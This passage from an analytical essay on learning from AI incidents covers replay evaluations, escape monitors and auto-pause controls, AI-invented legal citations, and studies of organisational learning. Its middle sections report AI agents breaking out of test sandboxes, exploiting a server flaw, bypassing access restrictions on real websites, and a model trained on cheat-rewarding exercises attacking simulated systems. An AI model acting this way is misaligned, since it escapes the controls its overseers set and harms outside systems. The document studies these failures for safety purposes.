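The evaluation would recreate the incident on a copy of the system. The agent would have to remove duplicate resources while working from an old file that also covered the live platform. The engineers would see whether it tried to delete everything. They should confirm that the original setup fails at least sometimes. If it never does, they have probably left out whatever caused the incident. They should also vary the names and surroundings, since a model that recognises a famous incident may pass without being any safer.

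An agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next, so the company has to decide how many clean runs to require. If an agent completes 300 runs without a dangerous deletion, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such deletions under those conditions is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would complete 300 clean runs only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

The company must also decide in advance which result will stop a release. In Anthropic's September replication of its own incident, the newer models still took severely harmful actions in almost a third of runs, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. People who disagree about releasing such a model could cite this result as a large improvement on Mythos 5 or as evidence of the failures that remain. If they agree on a threshold before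 anyone sees the score, they can't choose one to fit the result. The threshold can account for other safeguards, since these runs left out the filters Anthropic puts on its released models.

### How one company's incident changed another's practice

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for an outside review, it realised the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

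This is one of the clearest known examples of a published AI incident changing what another company did. It was also an unusually easy case, because both companies build the same kind of system and run the same kind of test, the incident was world news, and Anthropic had staff whose job was to look into such incidents. A hospital that reads about an incident at a benefits office has none of these advantages.

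Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, lists what it changed. The company concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, so it added several more:

- A monitor watches for attempts to escape. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Outside partners must confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
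- They must also check that the exercise can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't.
- Prompts must phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access").

The last item, about wording, follows from the causes of the incidents. Anthropic's partner had told Claude that it had no internet access when, by mistake, it did. That false statement may have encouraged Claude to treat real systems as simulated ones. Unlike such a statement, an instruction remains valid even when somebody has misconfigured the network.

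Anthropic paused its partners' security evaluations of unreleased models until these practices were in place, so the practices worked as a release criterion. OpenAI also built a check that doesn't depend on somebody deciding to act. Fortune (2026) reports that its new tools are meant to alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. In the July test at AISI, three days passed before anyone noticed. An agent can still do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, so blocking an action before it runs is safer where feasible.

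Anthropic also turned other organisations' incidents into tests by building simulations that drew on the AISI test and the Hugging Face break-in. It thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. Anthropic ran the simulations on a model it had deliberately trained on 80 flawed exercises, most of which rewarded cheating or could have. That model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated outside systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Nobody could have built such a test from a 500-character record, which is a strong practical argument for detailed disclosure.

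Anthropic's earlier efforts were strong but left gaps. In April it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults and kept each of those out of use until someone had fixed it. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed exercises stayed in use too long. The same spring, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins had happened, so a team could meet every criterion and still be exposed to that danger.

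### Cutting off the internet

On October 9, Anthropic published more cases of Claude doing things it should not have done, this time in a wider range of evaluations and in the company's own daily use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

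*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is about as strong as a corrective action can be, because a model that can't reach a real website can't submit a form on it, whatever its training or instructions, and the fix doesn't depend on testers remembering anything.

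The change has two weaknesses. It applies only to evaluations, but some of the cases came from internal use, where staff presumably want their agents to look things up online. It may also make evaluations less informative about how a model behaves when it is not contained. A company that wants to know how a model treats real websites now has to simulate them, and models often detect the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's exercises.

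For this reason, the suspension probably can't last forever, and the company should write down what would end it. One sensible condition would be that a monitor stops all of several hundred replays of the October cases. Without a written condition, access will probably return when a project needs it badly enough.

It is too early to say whether the suspension or the August changes have worked. The cases published in October may have happened well before the August changes, so they don't show that those changes failed.

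### Invented citations since *Mata v. Avianca*

Lawyers have had more public warning about AI inventing court opinions than almost any other profession has had about a single AI failure. In June 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The story was reported around the world. Software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that it would hopefully "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

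The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few where the court only suspected that AI was involved. Jones (2025), in a post to a system safety mailing list also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, recorded the total in July 2025. The database gave a total in May 2026, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave another in June. The latest comes from Vaquill, a legal technology company, which found 2,184 cases as of October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

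| Date | Cases in the database | Average number added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| July 16, 2025 | 212 | – |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 4.1 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total grew tenfold in fifteen months, even as courts kept imposing penalties. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", then fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the responsible lawyer to pay almost $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The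 Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

These figures show that three years of publicity and fines did not end the problem, but they don't establish that the fines had no effect. Lawyers and the public used AI far more in 2026 than in 2023, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations may have fallen while the number of cases rose. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for, so they catch errors that once went unnoticed. Charlotin adds cases when he finds them, so the pace in the table partly reflects how hard people are searching. Nobody knows how many cases there would have been if judges had not punished the first offenders.

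The count also includes many people who represent themselves. Of five cases the database lists from April to June 2023, three involved such people, although Willison describes it as a list of lawyers caught in the act. The warnings were never likely to reach them because they don't read the legal press, and no bar association can discipline them.

### Why fines may not be enough

A fine deters people who know they are taking a risk, but a lawyer who believes a citation is real has no reason to think about the fine. Fluent, correctly formatted citations are easy to believe. The fine also comes after the court and the other side have wasted their time.

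The judge in *Mata* penalized the lawyers partly because they stood by their citations when challenged and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. A lawyer who reads the decision carefully could conclude that they should admit mistakes quickly. That is good advice, but it doesn't prevent lawyers from filing invented citations in the first place.

Penalties can also leave working conditions unchanged. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct. The judge sanctioned two but spared the third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. This seems fair to the local lawyer, but the next one who gets a brief an hour before the deadline will have no more time to check it. A firm could fix that by requiring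 that local counsel have the final draft two days before the deadline, and whoever controls the filing account could enforce the rule.

The three-hour course is training, which is near the bottom of the hierarchy. A court rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) is slightly stronger because it specifies what people must check. It requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". But someone in a hurry can sign that statement without checking, so the rule is still a weak action unless something tests the claim.

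### What an automatic check would catch

Software can look up every citation in a brief and flag any it can't find. Charlotin has built such a checker, PelAIkan, which in June 2026 offered free checks of three documents a month. A checker is useful even if lawyers have to remember to run it, but it becomes a forced check when the firm's or court's filing system rejects any brief that hasn't passed.

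Charlotin's entry for *Mata* gives a rough idea of what this would achieve. It lists ten instances of invented case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of what a case said. Looking up each citation would have caught the invented case law, which would have been enough to stop the filing. Comparing quotations with the originals should have caught the false one. The misrepresentations are harder to catch, because somebody has to read the decision and compare it with the argument. Looking up citations wouldn't be enough for a brief like the one by the chair of the AI subcommittee, who cited real cases and described them wrongly.

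This gap may grow as tools get better at finding real cases, because a larger share of the remaining errors may be false descriptions of those cases, which a simple lookup wouldn't catch. Switching to a specialised research tool doesn't remove the danger. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The products have changed since, so current rates may be lower.

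An automatic check also produces false alarms, for example when a decision is too new or obscure to be in its database, so the system must allow overrides. People who see many false alarms will start to override the check without looking, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with flawed training exercises. Requiring the lawyer to attach a copy of any decision the checker can't find would make a careless override harder. A determined person could still attach an invented copy, as the lawyers in *Mata* did, but that is much closer to deliberate deception, which a fine is well suited to address.

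No published study seems to have compared automatic checks with fines, so the argument for checks rests on how they work. That argument is still strong when the problem is invented citations, because a lookup takes seconds, doesn't depend on the lawyer suspecting anything, and happens before the harm. If the court runs the lookup, it also covers people without a lawyer, who will never attend a firm's training. A law firm that can't change the court's system can add the check to its own, so that its lawyers can spend their time reading the cases to see whether they say what the brief claims.

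## Checking whether practice changed

A court that starts looking up every citation will want to know a year later whether fewer invented precedents reach its judges. The number of lawyers who took a course and their ratings of it don't measure this, even if the figures are accurate and encouraging.

### Four results that people confuse

Kirkpatrick's four levels of training evaluation, applied to AI incidents, measure whether learners liked the session, whether they can explain a case they have never seen, whether the team changed anything, and whether the harm became rarer.

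A short questionnaire shows whether people liked a session, which helps a teacher fix a dull hour or a confusing handout. But people can enjoy a story without learning anything they could use. The classroom study of the AIID asked mainly about students' motivation and values, so it can't show whether they could explain a new incident.

A teacher can test that by setting questions about an unfamiliar incident some weeks later and asking someone who doesn't know who attended to mark the answers. A good score doesn't show whether the same people would think of the lesson on a busy day, or could act on it if they did. For example, the lawyer who filed false quotations had led his firm's subcommittee on AI and would probably have scored well.

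An auditor checking whether a team changed its practice should test the system as well as read the meeting minutes, then test it again six months later in case someone has reversed the change.

Public databases are little help in checking whether practice changed. Atherton and McGregor sort responses to an incident into containment, correction, investigation, accountability, redress and governance change. A company can complete an investigation, pay a fine and refund its customers without changing the product. To count as a response, an action also has to concern that particular incident, so the database will seldom show that a different company changed something after reading the record. Even a change that an auditor has confirmed may not reduce harm, because staff may override a new check or make the same mistake one step later.

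Measuring whether harm became rarer requires counting both incidents and how much people used the system, and it takes a lot of use to detect a difference. If an agent causes 3 incidents per 10,000 tasks, a company needs about 160,000 tasks before a change in practice and as many after it for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has halved. The rate may also fall for reasons unrelated to the lesson, for example because the vendor released a better model in the same month.

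### Airlines and varied causes

Researchers have looked for falling rates of harm in industries with better incident records than AI. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) used accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997 to test whether an airline learns more when its past events had many different causes. Their main analysis covered 1,781 airline-years.

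They measured the variety of causes with the index −Σ p ln p, where p is each cause's share of the total. An airline whose events all had the same cause scores zero, and one with four equally common causes scores ln 4, or about 1.39. They looked back three years and gave recent events more weight. A 1995 Delta accident, in which a flight attendant was hurt in turbulence after failing to sit down, had one cause. A 1997 Southwest accident had six, including birds in an engine and a flight attendant who ordered an evacuation without telling the captain.

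The average airline had 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within events was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures the following year. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety across all of an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. Airlines with more varied events also had fewer pilot errors later.

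Haunschild and Sullivan think that accidents with varied causes lead an airline to look beyond "blame the pilot" explanations. One executive told them about two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace covers on the engines. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked more closely and found that its emphasis on punctual departures had led both the pilot and the crew to hurry. This supports teaching from several different kinds of incidents, although this airline had full access to both accidents.

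Closer investigation could also explain the result. Investigators who look harder tend to record more causes, and an airline under close investigation may also be under more pressure to improve. Variety across events was strongly correlated with the number of past events (r = .82), so their effects are hard to separate.

Major carriers, which fly many types of aircraft, did not benefit from varied causes. Their rates fell instead as the whole industry accumulated miles. They may have learned from other airlines' accidents, but technology and regulation also improved over those miles, and Haunschild and Sullivan's measure can't separate these effects.

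### Rockets and forgetting

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai used orbital rocket launches to study whether organisations improve with experience because of their successes or their failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success.

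They also estimated that, a year later, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure and 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held steady, about 70% of the knowledge from a failure and 4% of the knowledge from a success would remain after three years. The percentages describe how quickly the statistical link between past launches and later results faded, and nobody tested what the engineers remembered.

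These organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002 a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle *Atlantis* during launch, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated only briefly. A few months later foam struck *Columbia*, which was destroyed, killing its crew of seven. An inquiry then recommended 29 changes. Desai advises organisations to analyse small failures and near misses without waiting for a disaster (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

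Even a lesson from a serious failure may not last. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* proposes that serious errors push firms towards safety and away from aims such as efficiency and innovation, and that firms later swing back. A company that checks its corrective actions only in the month after an incident is checking them when they are most likely to be in place. It should check them again after a year or two, particularly those that depend on people remembering them.

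### Surgeons and their colleagues

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013), the study of heart surgeons that Bledow and colleagues cited, gives a less reassuring result. It followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts as they took up a new form of bypass surgery that doesn't stop the heart, covering 6,516 operations between 1999 and 2009. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and other risks, and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

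Surgeons did worse after their own failures. In the 2012 working version of the paper, each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with about 19% higher odds that the next patient would die. Each of the surgeon's own successes was associated with 0.7% lower odds, and each death among colleagues' patients at the same hospital with 3.5% lower odds. The last estimate is the least certain of the three (p < .10).

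KC and colleagues explain this by how people account for results. Surgeons may put their own failures down to bad luck or a very sick patient, but a colleague's failures down to something the colleague did, which they can then avoid. The data can't show what the surgeons were thinking, and a surgeon with declining skills would also have a run of deaths followed by more deaths. Even if the explanation is wrong, the result suggests that a hospital shouldn't leave the surgeon to learn from the death alone. Surgeons' own failures did less harm to their later results when they had more past successes or had seen more colleagues fail.

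A large review of this research, *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), reported the surgeons' result backwards, as evidence that past failures improved a surgeon's own results.

### Whose failures teach most

The three studies conflict on whether people and organisations improve after their own failures. Airlines and launch organisations seemed to improve, while surgeons got worse. Both findings could be true, because an organisation contains many people who watched somebody else fail. On KC and colleagues' estimates, if a surgeon had five colleagues with similar caseloads at the same hospital, their improvement would roughly offset the surgeon's decline.

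The studies also differ on minor events. Madsen and Desai found that organizations learned little from near misses, whereas airlines whose less serious incidents had varied causes later had fewer such incidents. American aviation's confidential reporting system may have made minor events easier to learn from.

AI incident databases depend mostly on people learning from failures in other organisations, and the evidence for that kind of learning is the weakest. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways had recommended changes to Concorde's water deflectors in 1995, but investigators of the 2000 crash found that Air France had not made them. Deaths at other hospitals had no significant effect on the surgeons, but a surgeon would rarely hear about a death at another hospital, let alone read a good account of it. The study of surgeons therefore shows only that failures elsewhere don't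 teach people merely by happening, and leaves open whether a written account would.

### Learning that appears in random data

A statistical problem affects this whole literature. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) generated random successes and failures, so no learning was possible, and ran the usual regression, which predicts each result from the numbers of past successes and past failures. The results showed statistically significant "learning" about half the time, when chance alone should produce it 5% of the time.

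Suppose a rocket fails at random in 1% of launches. If a researcher groups the launches by the number of earlier failures, each group is a run of successes that ends in one failure, because the launch after a failure belongs to the next group. Within each group, the failed launch is therefore the one with the most earlier successes. This biases the regression toward finding that successes make failure more likely, which in turn makes past failures look helpful.

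Bennett and Snyder then examined more than 111,000 American liver transplants. In the usual regression, transplant centres again appeared to learn from deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. Bennett and Snyder found no learning when they used a better method, which looked at the outcome of the previous transplant. A patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher if the previous patient had done so. The average risk was 1.1%.

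They list all three studies as using similar regressions, but say their own results don't necessarily refute any of them. The launch study seems the most vulnerable, since the error would produce exactly its main finding. The error can't explain why surgeons did worse after their own failures, because it would produce the opposite pattern. The airline finding about varied causes is less directly affected, but the finding that more past accidents led to fewer later ones is open to the same doubt. Organisations plausibly learn from failures, but these studies are poor evidence of how much, and none of them tested whether people learned by reading about an incident.

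### Counting incidents and counting use

A company can use a simpler calculation to check whether its own agents have become safer. In an invented example, a company recorded 12 incidents in 40,000 agent tasks, restricted the agents' permissions, and then recorded 9 incidents in 90,000 tasks.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 40,000 | 90,000 | |
| Reported incidents | 12 | 9 | Down 25% |
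| Reported incidents per 10,000 tasks | 3.0 | 1.0 | Down 67% |
| Share of incidents that staff reported | 30% | 60% | |
| Estimated actual incidents | 40 | 15 | |
| Estimated actual incidents per 10,000 tasks | 10.0 | 1.7 | Down 83% |

The count fell by a quarter, but the company ran more than twice as many tasks, so the reported rate fell by two thirds. The rate ratio is 1.0 / 3.0, or 0.33. With so few incidents, chance could account for some of the fall. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

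√(1/12 + 1/9) ≈ 0.44

To get a 95% confidence interval, the company divides and multiplies 0.33 by e^(1.96 × 0.44), or about 2.4. The interval runs from 0.14 to 0.79, so the true fall in the reported rate could be anywhere from 21% to 86%. If several incidents came from one faulty release, they aren't independent and the interval is too narrow.

Suppose the share of incidents that staff reported rose from 30% to 60%, perhaps because the company had stopped punishing people for honest mistakes. The 12 reports then represent about 40 actual incidents, and the 9 represent about 15. This halves the ratio to 0.17, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.40 if both shares are exact. The report counts understated the improvement because staff had begun reporting a larger share of incidents.

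If reporting had instead fallen from 60% to 30%, the ratio would be 0.67, with an interval of 0.28 to 1.58, and the company couldn't tell whether its agents had become safer. A manager who makes staff afraid to report incidents can make the results look better even if safety hasn't improved.

The company can estimate the reporting share by comparing staff reports with a second source, such as an automatic monitor. If the monitor finds 20 incidents in the first period and staff reported 6 of them, the share is about 30%. This estimate assumes that staff and the monitor detect incidents independently. But both will probably detect the obvious ones, so the true share is likely lower.

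The fall may still not be due to the new permissions. Companies tend to act after an unusually bad period, and the next period would often look better even without a change. The later tasks may also have been easier. A company with several teams can address much of this problem by first restricting permissions in a few randomly chosen teams and comparing them with the rest.

### Why public counts can't serve as rates

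A public database gives only one figure in that calculation, the number of reported incidents. The amount of use and the share of incidents that become public can both change greatly from year to year.

Even the number of reported incidents is unstable. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company's total can change without any new incident when editors merge two entries for the company. The news report that brings an incident into the database may appear years after the incident, so recent periods can look safer than they were. When a count falls, the earlier and later figures may also be for different systems sold under the same name.

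A public count can show that a failure continues, as Charlotin's database does for invented citations. To find out whether the rate has fallen since 2023, researchers would need a random sample of briefs from each year and a way to tell which ones lawyers drafted with AI.

### A trial of the causal supplement

Nobody seems to have tested whether engineers learn more from a causal supplement, such as the one for the Tempe crash, than from a standard record. The building-site experiment with three accident reports can't answer this question, because the reports contained different facts. A feasible trial would keep the facts the same.

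Researchers could recruit 400 engineers from several companies and randomly assign them to two groups. One group would read the standard record of the crash with a plain list of facts. The other would read the supplement, which uses the same facts to explain the causes. Both texts should take about twenty minutes to read, and an outside reviewer should confirm that they contain the same facts.

Each engineer would then review the design of an unfamiliar system and list what to change before launch. In one design, for example, a pharmacy plans to use AI to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. The pharmacy would switch off its old automatic alerts, which cause many false alarms, and rely on one pharmacist to catch the AI system's rare mistakes. The review should not mention cars. A second design, like the museum case in the teaching session, should contain a danger the lesson doesn't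 apply to, such as a system that sends patients' records to the wrong clinic.

Two people would score the answers without knowing which text each engineer had read. The researchers should decide in advance that the main measure is whether the engineer notices that the pharmacy is removing a safeguard and proposes a change to the system, such as keeping the alerts for the most dangerous combinations. If 30% of the engineers who read the standard record do this, a trial with 160 engineers in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% in the other group. Starting with 400 engineers would leave the required 320 if a fifth drop out.

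Four months later, the engineers would review another unfamiliar design. If their employers agreed, the scorers would also examine designs the engineers had produced at work since the first session and count the changes that kept or replaced a safeguard. Colleagues may share what they read, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Assigning whole teams at random would reduce this problem but require more people.

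The clearest result against the supplement would be no useful difference after four months. If 48 of 160 engineers who read the standard record succeeded, and 50 of 160 who read the supplement did, the difference would be about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to 11. That would rule out the 15-point gain the trial was designed to detect, and the extra work of writing supplements for engineers to read on their own would be hard to justify. A first-day advantage that disappeared by the follow-up would also count against the supplement, since engineers rarely face a similar decision the day they read a record.

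The supplement could also do harm. If its readers missed more of the danger in the second design, it would have narrowed their attention, as the general's story did for some of Gick and Holyoak's students. If they reviewed unfamiliar designs better but made no more changes at work, they would have learned something from the supplement, and the researchers should next find out whether the engineers lacked the time or authority to apply what they learned.
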